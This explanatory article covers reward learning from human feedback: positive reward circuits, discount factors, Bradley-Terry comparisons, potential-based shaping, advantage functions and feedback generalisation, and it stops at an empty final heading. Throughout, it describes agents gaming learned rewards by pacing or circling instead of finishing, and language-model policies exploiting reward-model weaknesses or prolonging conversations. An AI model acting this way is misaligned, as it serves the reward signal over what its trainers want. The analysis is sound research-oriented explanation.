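# Unintended behaviour from reward models trained on human feedback, and how feedback generalises across states

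## How an agent learns from approval and disapproval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a computer program using people's judgements of what it does. A person watches the program (the agent) and approves or disapproves of its actions, or picks the better of two attempts. A second program, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how the person would rate behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has judged. The agent then trains on these predictions. Researchers developed the approach on simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

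An agent that learns from approval can learn to put off finishing its task. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a trainer who wants a robot to come to her, approves every move that helps and withholds approval from all other moves. The simulated robot in the paper's experiments needs 19 moves to reach its goal on a small grid. If she trained that robot this way, it would collect 19 approvals by walking straight to her, and the session would then end. If it instead alternated between stepping forward and back, it would collect one approval every two moves for as long as it continued. After 40 moves it would have 20, one more than the direct route yields. A robot built to maximise its total approval, with no time limit, will therefore learn to walk back and forth, even though the trainer never approved a step away from her.

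Real trainers do give feedback that can encourage an agent to pace up and down. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a garden path to a house. Seventeen of the trainers tended to praise a dog for any step on the path, even one that led away from the door, which makes pacing even more rewarding. The dogs followed a script, so the experiment shows what people reward but not what a learning dog would have done.

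### States, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* (for the grid robot, the cell it stands in) and takes an *action* (a move up, down, left or right). It then receives a *reward*, a number that depends on the state and the action, and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, however the agent got there. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may assign one action to each state or give each action a probability.

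The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count towards the return. Three approvals in a row, worth 1 each, make a return of 3 if γ = 1, 2.71 if γ = 0.9, and 1 if γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate reward counts, while an agent with γ near 1 is *non-myopic*. Interpreting γ also requires knowing the length of a time step. Knox and Stone mention a project with γ = 0.99 in which each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of its full value.

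The *value* of a state is the return that an agent can expect from it. A state's value can differ from the reward for reaching it. The pacing robot gets no reward when it steps back, but the cell behind it has a high value because the robot can step forward again from there.

An *episodic* task ends at a final state, such as the goal. The agent then starts afresh, and nothing it receives afterwards counts towards its earlier actions. A *continuing* task has no such end, though it can use the same grid. In Knox and Stone's continuing version, a robot that enters the goal goes back to the start, and the approval it receives on the next lap still counts towards the moves that took it to the goal. The two versions look much the same to the trainer, but their returns differ a great deal, because reaching the goal ends all further approval in the episodic version and allows more of it in the continuing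 one.

### Fitting a model, then acting on it

A designer could use each press of the approval button directly as the agent's reward, but for large systems this would take too much human labour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that agents like theirs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, their human judges had to look at less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

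The method has two steps. In the first, the designer fits the reward model to the recorded feedback, which is ordinary supervised learning: the inputs are situations and actions, and the labels are the person's judgements. In the second, the agent uses the model's output as its reward. How it does so depends on what it knows about its surroundings. Knox and Stone's robot knows where every move leads, so it can plan. Its planning method, value iteration, sweeps over the grid and sets the value of each cell to that of the best move from it:

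V(s) ← max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here R̂(s, a) is the predicted approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the cell the move leads to. After enough sweeps, the approval the robot can expect near the goal also counts toward the values of cells far from it. An agent without a map of its surroundings has to find a good policy by trial and error, using the predicted approval as it would use the score in a game.

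In practice the two steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps changing as the person gives more feedback, and the agent has to keep adjusting to it. Between changes, the predicted approval for an action stays the same however often the agent repeats it. A human trainer might get bored with a robot that paces, but the reward model's predictions won't fall until it receives new feedback.

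### TAMER

The best-studied method for learning from live approval is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone introduced. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, gives the clearest account of how it works. They used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

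Because people need time to react, TAMER first has to estimate which action the trainer meant. It assumes that the trainer is responding to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the button press, with every moment in that window equally likely, and divides the reward among recent actions accordingly. If Nexi switched from turning to moving forward half a second before the press, each action takes up half of the window and, in simplified terms, gets a label of +0.5. If an action receives shares from several presses, they are added together.

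These labels are then used to train a regression model, meaning any model that predicts a number from examples. Nexi's reward model had two inputs, the distance and the angle to an object that the trainer could move. To predict the approval for moving forward, it averaged the labels from past occasions of moving forward when the object had been in the most similar positions, after shrinking each label towards zero according to how dissimilar the position was. The number of labels averaged grew with the square root of the number of samples, so with 30 samples it averaged five. A single button press therefore affected the predictions for a region of positions.

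Finally the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted approval in its present state:

a = argmax over a of R̂(s, a)

A TAMER agent is fully myopic because it chooses actions without considering future feedback. Its designers assumed that a trainer already considers where an action will lead before she approves of it, so her signal reflects her full judgement and the agent does not need to add up later signals. The drawback is that she must teach the robot the right action everywhere, such as turning left at a certain corner, and cannot simply convey that it should reach the door.

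Knox and colleagues taught the robot Nexi five behaviours, including driving up to the object and turning away from it, without altering the algorithm. The first author was the only trainer, so the result shows that the method can work for an expert but gives little evidence of how well it would work for a novice. Nearly all the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the trainer thought the robot was doing and what it was doing. For example, Nexi took a moment to change its motion visibly, so approval could be credited to the wrong action. To fix this, the researchers lengthened the actions to 1.5 seconds, and turns to 2.5. A reward model fits whatever labels the credit assignment produces, and some of them may record a judgement that the trainer never made.

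### Learning from comparisons

Scoring behaviour in numbers is hard to do consistently. Christiano and colleagues asked for less. Their judges saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare. To turn such choices into a reward, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps in clip A. Then

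P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, each clip has an even chance of being preferred. If clip A's sum is higher by 1, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88 per cent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate one player's chance of winning.

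The researchers adjusted the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose. A choice with a predicted probability of 73 per cent adds 0.31, and one with 27 per cent adds 1.31, so unlikely choices change the model's predictions most. Because people sometimes make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten is random. They trained simulated robots this way with 700 comparisons per task. With about an hour of a person's time, they also taught a backflip, for which a reward would have been hard to write by hand.

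A reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted odds that a person prefers one clip to another of equal length. In TAMER, not pressing the button counts as zero, but with comparisons the designer has to choose the zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. As Knox and Stone note, an added constant leaves the best policy unchanged in a continuing task, but this is not true in an episodic task, where a large enough bonus on every step makes it more rewarding to delay the end.

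### Training language models

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on responses written by people. Next they collect comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single numerical score instead of words. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that score well, commonly with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

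Liu and colleagues give an example from a public set of comparisons. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the longer answer, presumably because it was right. But the label records only which answer the annotator chose, so a reward model could fit it just as well by rewarding length or caution.

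Developers therefore do not maximise the score alone. The usual objective, averaged over prompts x and responses y, is

r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy π has moved from it. To calculate KL, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and average this over the new policy's responses. A response that is now ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 to that average. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy free to drift may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. The penalty keeps the policy's text close to the kind it produced at the start. This slows over-optimisation but does not repair the reward model, and if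 τ is too large the policy hardly learns anything. Direct preference optimisation is a newer alternative that adjusts the policy from the comparisons in one stage, with no separate reward model.

Many of these methods treat each prompt as independent. The interaction ends once the response is scored, so at the level of whole responses the model has no later reward to pursue, unlike a robot that can return to the same cell and collect the reward again.

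### Tables and shared parameters

A *tabular* learner stores a separate number for each state, or for each pair of state and action. Ho, in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, uses the well-known example of Q-learning. After each action, Q-learning moves one table entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best entry for the next state, and leaves all other entries unchanged. If the agent is non-myopic, the change can still affect earlier states when the agent later updates them, but it spreads to states that lead to the changed one, whether or not they resemble it. With *function approximation*, the agent computes its numbers from shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so feedback on one state also shifts the numbers for similar states. Large tasks require function approximation because no person can judge every state of a video game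 or every possible sentence. Knox and Stone's grid robot is close to tabular, since its reward model generalises only slightly between neighbouring cells. The reward model for a language model is at the other extreme. In its simplest form, it applies the same weights to a few thousand features of every response.

### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone separate two standards of success. The *learning objective* is what the designers build the agent to maximise, such as the discounted sum of predicted approval. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants done, such as reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. The agent has no access to the task objective. It can do badly by the trainer's standard because it fails to maximise the learning objective, or because maximising that objective doesn't accomplish the task. On the grid, the robot's program could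 sweep over all 30 cells about 40 times during each step, so its behaviour was close to the best possible for its current reward model. Weak optimisation is therefore unlikely to explain why such a robot fails to reach the goal.

The gap between the objectives can arise because the reward model mispredicts the person, as one that has learned to score length would. It can also arise when the model is accurate. The pacing robot's model may predict perfectly that the trainer approves of each step forward, but the robot goes wrong by adding the approvals up. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) respond by redefining the problem in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. In their definition, the trainer has a target policy in mind and the agent's goal is to learn that policy from the feedback, so a positive signal means "that was good" and is not a reward to accumulate.

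Designers who have the agent maximise the sum of future feedback must still choose a discount factor and decide whether the task ends at the goal. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone asked which discount factor gives the best result by the trainer's measure when the agent maximises its own objective as well as it can. The trainer controls only the feedback, and in the grid experiments the researchers did not tell trainers what number each key press stood for.

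## Why repetition can earn the most reward

The robot that paces instead of coming to its trainer is an example of what Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem. A *positive circuit*, sometimes called a "positive reward cycle", is a loop of behaviour that the agent can repeat indefinitely and whose predicted rewards sum to more than zero each time. Most tasks contain loops. An agent that can walk from one cell to the next can usually walk back, and an agent that can stand still has a loop one step long. In a task with continuous positions, a robot may never return to exactly the same spot, but it can keep passing through the same small region. Whether any loop has a positive sum depends on the feedback, but at least one probably does, because people tend to approve more than they disapprove.

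### A corridor with a goal at the end

For example, an agent might move along a corridor with a goal at one end. The reward model predicts +1 for a step towards the goal, −0.5 for a step away from it and +10 for entering it, which ends the episode. A sensible trainer would give rewards with the same signs.

Suppose the agent stands in the last cell before the goal and γ = 1. If it enters the goal now, it earns 10. If it first steps back and then forward again, it earns −0.5 + 1 + 10 = 10.5. Every extra lap like this adds another 0.5, so no plan that ends at the goal can be the best one. Pacing forever has an infinite return, which beats the finite return of any route into the goal. Raising the goal reward to 1,000 doesn't help, because each lap before finishing still adds 0.5.

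The same argument applies to any episodic task with a positive circuit and γ = 1, which is the conventional choice for episodic tasks. In the corridor, the trainer could remove the problem by penalising a step back at least as heavily as she rewards a step forward. In a larger task she would have to do this for every loop the agent could find, and Knox and Stone suspect that people would find it very unnatural to give feedback this way.

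### How much discounting it takes

With γ below 1, an endless loop has a finite return. A reward of c on every step is worth c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, as Knox and Stone calculate, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50. The robot from the previous section has such a loop, since it earns one approval every two moves by pacing. Its 19-move walk to the trainer is worth only 17.4 at the same discount factor. To make the robot finish, the trainer would have to make the last move worth about 50 approvals.

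In the corridor, a loop that starts in the last cell begins with a step back, so its return is

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

Entering the goal at once is worth 10 whatever the discount factor.

| γ | Return from pacing | Return from entering the goal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 10 | Enter |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 10 | Enter |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 10 | Enter |
| 0.98 | 12.1 | 10 | Pace |
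| 0.99 | 24.6 | 10 | Pace |
| 0.999 | 249.6 | 10 | Pace |

Pacing earns more than finishing when γ is above about 0.976. A lap earns γ − 0.5 but delays the 10 points by two steps, which lowers their discounted value by 10(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, the lap earns 0.4 and the delay loses 1.9, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.99, the lap earns 0.49 and the delay loses only 0.2, so the agent keeps pacing. Raising the prize to 100 points increases the loss from delay, but only raises the threshold to about 0.9975.

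Above the threshold, an agent that starts further back does better by walking up to the last cell before it starts pacing, because it collects its +1 rewards early. The trainer would therefore see it come within one step of the goal, turn back, return and turn back again.

A myopic agent (γ = 0) considers only the immediate reward. It chooses +1 over −0.5 in most of the corridor and +10 over −0.5 in the last cell, so it walks straight to the goal.

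### The same corridor without an end

If the task is instead continuing, the agent collects its 10 points when it enters the goal and goes back to a start three steps away. A complete trip earns 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 in three steps, an average of 4 per step. Pacing earns 0.5 every two steps, or 0.25 per step. At γ = 0.99, an agent in the last cell can expect about 403 from finishing and starting again, compared with 24.6 from pacing. With γ = 1 both totals are infinite, but the averages still show that completing trips is better.

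The feedback is exactly the same as before, but the agent no longer gives up any later reward by finishing.

Pacing can still earn the most reward in a continuing task if the loop's average reward is higher than that of a trip through the goal. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, some dog trainers praised any step on the path. A reward model trained on their feedback might predict +1 for every step and nothing extra for arriving. Walking to the goal and pacing would then both average +1 per step, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the goal, and a small error in the model could lead it to choose either one.

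### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward in the corridor. A step forward then earns +0.5, a step back −1 and entering the goal +9.5. In the episodic version, each lap of pacing loses 0.5, so the agent finishes whatever its discount factor. In the continuing version, a trip through the goal averages 3.5 per step and pacing averages −0.25. The gap is still 3.75, so the agent behaves as it did before the change.

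The effect of adding a constant c to every reward depends on how many times each policy collects it. In a continuing task, every policy runs forever, so the constant raises every return by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In an episodic task with γ = 1, a policy that finishes after T steps gains cT, so a positive constant favours policies that take longer and a negative one favours policies that finish sooner. If the task always lasts the same number of steps, the ranking doesn't change, because T is the same for every policy.

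Subtracting a large constant to be safe can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the episodic corridor has a pit one step behind the start, where falling in earns −5 and ends the episode. The agent walks to the goal instead, because the walk earns 12 in all. If the designer subtracts 9 from every reward, the three-step walk totals −15 and the fall −14, so the agent does best by going into the pit.

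### What comparisons leave undetermined

A designer who learns a reward model from comparisons can't determine this constant from the data. Suppose a person compares two clips from the corridor, each two steps long. The first shows two steps forward, and its rewards sum to 2. The second shows a step forward followed by a step back, and its rewards sum to 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the person will choose the first clip 82 per cent of the time. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward, the sums become 1 and −0.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the prediction doesn't change.

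The two reward models fit any set of such comparisons equally well. Yet in the episodic corridor, a far-sighted agent paces under one of them and finishes under the other. Unless the designer deliberately chooses between them, details such as the reward model's starting weights determine which one is learned. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how serious the effect can be, using a grid task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal altogether. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error.

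Christiano and colleagues set the average of their predicted rewards to zero. This is a convention, and the judges' choices provide no evidence that zero is right for a task that can end early. Researchers often avoid the question by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues think researchers may do this partly because learning from comparisons has given poor results in tasks of variable length.

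They propose a stopgap for tasks that do end early. After the agent reaches a final state, the clip continues with extra steps in which the agent stays there, and the designer sets the reward for these steps to zero. A person might then compare a clip of the agent entering the goal and taking one extra step, which total 10, with a clip of a step back and a step forward, which total 0.5. The difference is 9.5. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward except those for extra steps, the totals become 9.5 and −0.5, and the difference rises to 10. The constant no longer cancels because it is subtracted once from the first clip and twice from the second.

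The comparisons now give some information about the constant, but very little in this example, because differences of 9.5 and 10 both imply that a person will almost always choose the goal. A designer would need comparisons between more closely matched options to tell the two models apart. The extra steps still matter in practice. In episodic grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that the usual method did "catastrophically poorly" without them, whether people made the comparisons or a formula generated them.

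### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

Designers encountered positive circuits, loops of behaviour that earn net reward, before anyone connected them with human approval. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned a reward when it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned away. The paper reports, in a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

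Rewards of this kind are called *shaping rewards*. A designer adds them because a reward at the goal alone gives a learner very little to go on until it has found the goal. Klassen's slides present the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might express how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

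F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A loop starts and ends at the same potential, so with γ = 1 its shaping rewards sum to zero.

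Klassen illustrates this with a row of four states leading to a goal. The step into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so pacing back and forth gains 1 per lap. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives +2, but a step back gives −4. Each lap then loses 2, as it would without shaping.

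With γ below 1, the shaping rewards around a single loop need not sum to zero, but shaping still does not change which policy is best. On an endless path, the discounted total approaches −Φ(s₀). On a path that ends at the goal, it equals −Φ(s₀) if the designer gives the goal a potential of zero. This amount depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions cannot change it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with the shaping rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

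The corridor feedback almost has this form. If each state's potential is minus its distance from the goal, then with γ = 1 a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −1. If the trainer takes away only 0.5 for a step back, the agent gains 0.5 each time it steps forward and back. The theorem's guarantee holds for shaping rewards computed from a potential. It doesn't extend to approval, because a person pressing buttons has no reason to make her rewards cancel around every loop. Knox and Stone, who knew this literature, believed they were the first to connect positive circuits with human-generated reward and with whether a task is episodic.

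### Mistaking advantage for reward

Ng, Harada and Russell identified the value of the state under the best policy, V\*(s), as an especially helpful potential. When a designer adds the shaping rewards from this potential, every state has an optimal value of zero and the agent has much less to learn. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that reward models learned from comparisons may already approximate this shaped reward, though their designers did not intend it.

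The Bradley-Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues applied it, assumes that a person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose the true task in the corridor is to reach the goal quickly, and the agent loses 1 point per step. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Most people would surely pick the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues had people compare clips from a delivery game on a grid, and regret predicted the choices better than the sum of rewards did.

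If people do judge by regret, then a reward model fitted to their comparisons learns the *optimal advantage function*:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. In the corridor, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2.

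An agent that treats these numbers as rewards and adds them up still behaves well. No action earns more than zero, so no policy can have a positive return and no loop can have a positive sum. Some action in every state earns exactly zero, so the agent can always achieve a return of zero. Every state therefore has an optimal value of zero, and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. This is true for any discount factor, so the same actions are optimal for a myopic agent and a far-sighted one.

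This safety depends on the learned reward function having its zero in the right place, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine. If the function is too high by 1.5 everywhere, a step forward in the corridor earns +1.5, a step back earns −0.5, and pacing back and forth gains 1 per lap. Estimation errors that differ from state to state can also create a loop with positive total reward.

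Knox and colleagues tested the effect in 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds of at most ten cells. The best policy was to finish in some grids and to carry on forever in others. They generated 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons by the regret formula and learned the advantage function from them. The first agent chose the action with the highest learned advantage in its current state. The second treated the learned advantages as rewards and maximised their sum. They expected the second agent never to finish when the best loop in the grid had a positive sum, and to finish when every loop had a negative sum, even if it should not. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's sum correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

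These results are strong evidence for the mechanism, but they provide little evidence of how often it would cause trouble with human judges or in larger tasks, because the comparisons came from the same formula that the theory assumes and the grids were tiny. Knox and colleagues also do not know what makes the best loop come out positive or negative in a given case, so a designer cannot yet predict which bias to expect.

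The simplest remedy is to choose the action with the highest learned advantage, as the first agent did. Adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest, so the highest needn't be zero. TAMER agents choose actions this way. Another remedy is to subtract the highest learned advantage in each state from all the advantages there, so that the best action's advantage becomes zero. After this correction, the two agents performed identically in all 90 grids. Knox and colleagues nevertheless advise against it, because if people were judging by summed reward, the correction could change which policy is best. Adding empty steps after the end of an episode also helps. In a test on 30 larger grids, this moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, and more so with more comparisons, but never all the way.

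For language models, the argument offers an explanation of why developers of chat systems commonly treat each response as a separate task, which otherwise looks arbitrary given that the conversation continues. This practice in effect sets γ to 0, which ignores everything a response leads to later in the conversation if the reward model predicts summed reward. But if the reward model has learned advantages, the judges have already taken those consequences into account, and picking the highest-scoring response is correct. If a developer instead trained a policy to maximise the same reward model's total over a whole conversation, the undetermined constant would count once for every turn. Depending on the constant's sign, the policy would gain by prolonging conversations or cutting them short.

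## How feedback on one state changes predictions for others

In the corridor from the previous section, the reward model made a prediction for every step, including steps the trainer might never have seen. How much her feedback changes the predictions for those steps depends on how the model represents a situation.

### One update, many predictions

A linear reward model describes each situation x with a list of numbers, its *features* φ(x), and predicts approval as a weighted sum of them:

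R̂(x) = w·φ(x)

Here x may be a state, a state together with an action, or a prompt together with a response. The dot means that the model multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. When a person gives feedback h on x, a standard training step moves the weights so as to reduce the error:

w ← w + α(h − R̂(x)) φ(x)

The step size α sets how far they move. Every other prediction uses the same weights, so the prediction for another situation x′ changes by

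α(h − R̂(x)) φ(x)·φ(x′)

The last factor, φ(x)·φ(x′), is the *overlap* between the two situations. It depends only on the features, not on what the person thinks of x′. A table is the special case in which each situation has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so different situations have zero overlap.

Suppose states A and B have an overlap of 0.6 with each other and 1 with themselves. The step size is 0.5, and all predictions start at 0. The trainer approves of A (+1) and later disapproves of B (−1).

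| Feedback so far | A, shared features | B, shared features | A, table | B, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval of A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then disapproval of B | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Approval of A raises the model's prediction for A to 0.5 and its prediction for B by 0.6 times as much, to 0.3. When the trainer then disapproves of B, the error is −1.3, and the prediction for B falls by 0.65. The prediction for A falls by 0.6 times that amount, or 0.39, to 0.11. The model has lost most of what it had learned about A, though the trainer never withdrew her approval. In the table, the prediction for A stays at 0.5.

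### When more feedback separates two states

If the trainer keeps approving of A and never comments on B, the prediction for A approaches 1 and the prediction for B approaches 0.6. More approval of A won't lower the prediction for B, so she has to judge B as well. If she alternates between approving of A and disapproving of B, the predictions reach 0.91 and −0.95 after ten rounds and continue towards +1 and −1. The predictions take longer to separate when the states overlap more. At an overlap of 0.6, the remaining error halves about every two and a half rounds, but at 0.95, halving it takes about 21 rounds.

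At an overlap of 1, A and B have identical features, so the model makes the same prediction for both, however much feedback it receives. That prediction eventually swings between +⅓ after each approval and −⅓ after each disapproval, so the latest button press determines how the agent behaves in both states. This happens whenever the trainer reacts to something that isn't an input to the model. For example, the robot Nexi's reward model received only the distance and angle to an object, so no trainer could have taught Nexi to approach red objects and avoid blue ones.

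With more than two states, a linear model can match any pattern of feedback as long as no state's features are a weighted sum of the others'. For example, if state C has features halfway between those of A and B, its prediction is always the average of theirs, so the model cannot predict +1 for A, −1 for B and +1 for C. A model with n features can therefore fit arbitrary feedback on at most n states. Liu and colleagues list language models with between 768 and 12,288 features per response. People can write far more responses than that, so a linear reward model built on fixed features has to score nearly all of them by generalising.

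Comparisons spread in a similar way. For a linear reward model, as Liu and colleagues show, learning from comparisons is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. Suppose response y₁ beats response y₂, and the model gave this choice a probability of P. One training step changes the score of a third response y by

α(1 − P) [φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)]·φ(y)

The third response's predicted reward rises if it shares more features with the winner than with the loser. After the comparison about South Africa's president, for example, the predicted reward may also rise for other long and cautious answers. Any feature that the two compared answers share equally cancels out, so the comparison doesn't change its weight.

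### Overlap in a neural network

A neural network learns its own features, so the overlap between two situations can change during training. For a small training step the formula still holds approximately, with the features replaced by gradients:

overlap(x, x′) = ∇R̂(x)·∇R̂(x′)

The gradient ∇R̂(x) lists how much a slight increase in each network parameter would change the prediction for x. Two situations overlap strongly if changing the same parameters moves both predictions in the same direction. This overlap is called the *neural tangent kernel*. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel but describes it as hard to use, because it sums over every parameter and changes whenever the parameters do.

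Researchers disagree about how much the change matters. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) shows that in an infinitely wide network the overlaps stay at their starting values, which makes the network equivalent to a linear model with fixed features. But the *Pre-Strings Lectures* argue that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Fine-tuning may be closer to the fixed case, however. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model stays close to linear during fine-tuning if developers use regularisation, a penalty on large changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that the ranking of examples by their influence on one another stays fairly stable.

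If these results carry over to reward models fine-tuned from language models, much of how feedback generalises is set before the models are trained on any comparisons. Unlike the linear model in the example, a network can still learn features that reduce or increase the overlap between A and B.

### Reward model, value function and policy

Feedback can spread between states in an agent's reward model, which predicts approval, its value function, which predicts return, and its policy, which chooses actions. A designer can build each of these as a table or with shared parameters. Knox and Stone's grid robot has a reward model with shared features and a value table with one entry per cell. In another of their tasks, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the value function has 4,803 shared features. A TAMER agent needs no separate value function, because with γ = 0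 the predicted approval is the value of an action. When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, feedback generalises first in the reward model and then in the policy.

Errors in the reward model and errors in the value estimates need different evidence to correct them. Suppose the trainer has approved of A once, the reward model predicts 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and the agent can stand still in B. With γ = 0.9 and a value table, standing still in B has a value of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, six times the predicted approval for A. The table's values are correct for the predicted rewards, so the error is in the reward model. The agent will keep standing in B until someone gives feedback that lowers the prediction there.

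Suppose instead that the reward model is a table and the value function has shared features. The trainer's approval of A leaves the predicted reward in B at 0, but when the agent raises its value for A, its value for B rises too. The agent may then go to B, receive no reward, and lower its value for B again. It can correct this error through its own experience, without the trainer, although lowering the value of B also lowers the value of A.

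Feedback on one state can also affect others through the policy, if the policy shares parameters across states. When training makes an action more likely in one state, the action also becomes more likely in similar states, even if the reward model scores it badly there. The reward model can correct this, but only in states that come up during training.

### How much leaks in the grid world

Knox and Stone call the grid robot's reward model "pseudo-tabular", and how close it is to a table can be calculated from their settings. The model has one feature centred on each cell, with a value that falls off with distance d as exp(−d²/2σ²). They set σ² = 0.05, and neighbouring cells are a distance of 1 apart, so each feature equals 1 in its own cell and exp(−10), or about 0.00005, in a neighbouring one. A further feature, the *bias*, equals 0.1 in every cell. The calculation below considers one action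 and assumes that each action has its own set of features, as in the car's value function.

A cell's overlap with itself is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. Its overlap with a neighbour is about 0.0101 and with a distant cell 0.01. The step size is 0.2, so a first label of +1 raises the prediction for the judged cell by 0.202, for a neighbour by 0.00202 and for a distant cell by 0.002. The prediction for every other cell therefore rises by about 1 per cent as much as the prediction for the judged cell. Nearly all of that rise comes from the bias feature, so predictions for distant cells change almost as much as those for neighbours.

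Small predicted rewards in states without feedback can add up over many steps. Suppose the trainer approves of moving up in ten cells until the model predicts 1 in each, and gives no other feedback. The model then predicts about 0.09 for moving up in every other cell. A robot that pushes against a wall stays where it is, so it could collect this 0.09 on every step by pushing up against a wall in a part of the grid the trainer has never judged. For a far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99, doing so forever is worth about 9, a hundred times the reward for one step, although loops through approved cells would usually give a higher total. A myopic agent ignores the 0.09 wherever another action has a higher predicted reward.

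### States that no feedback has reached

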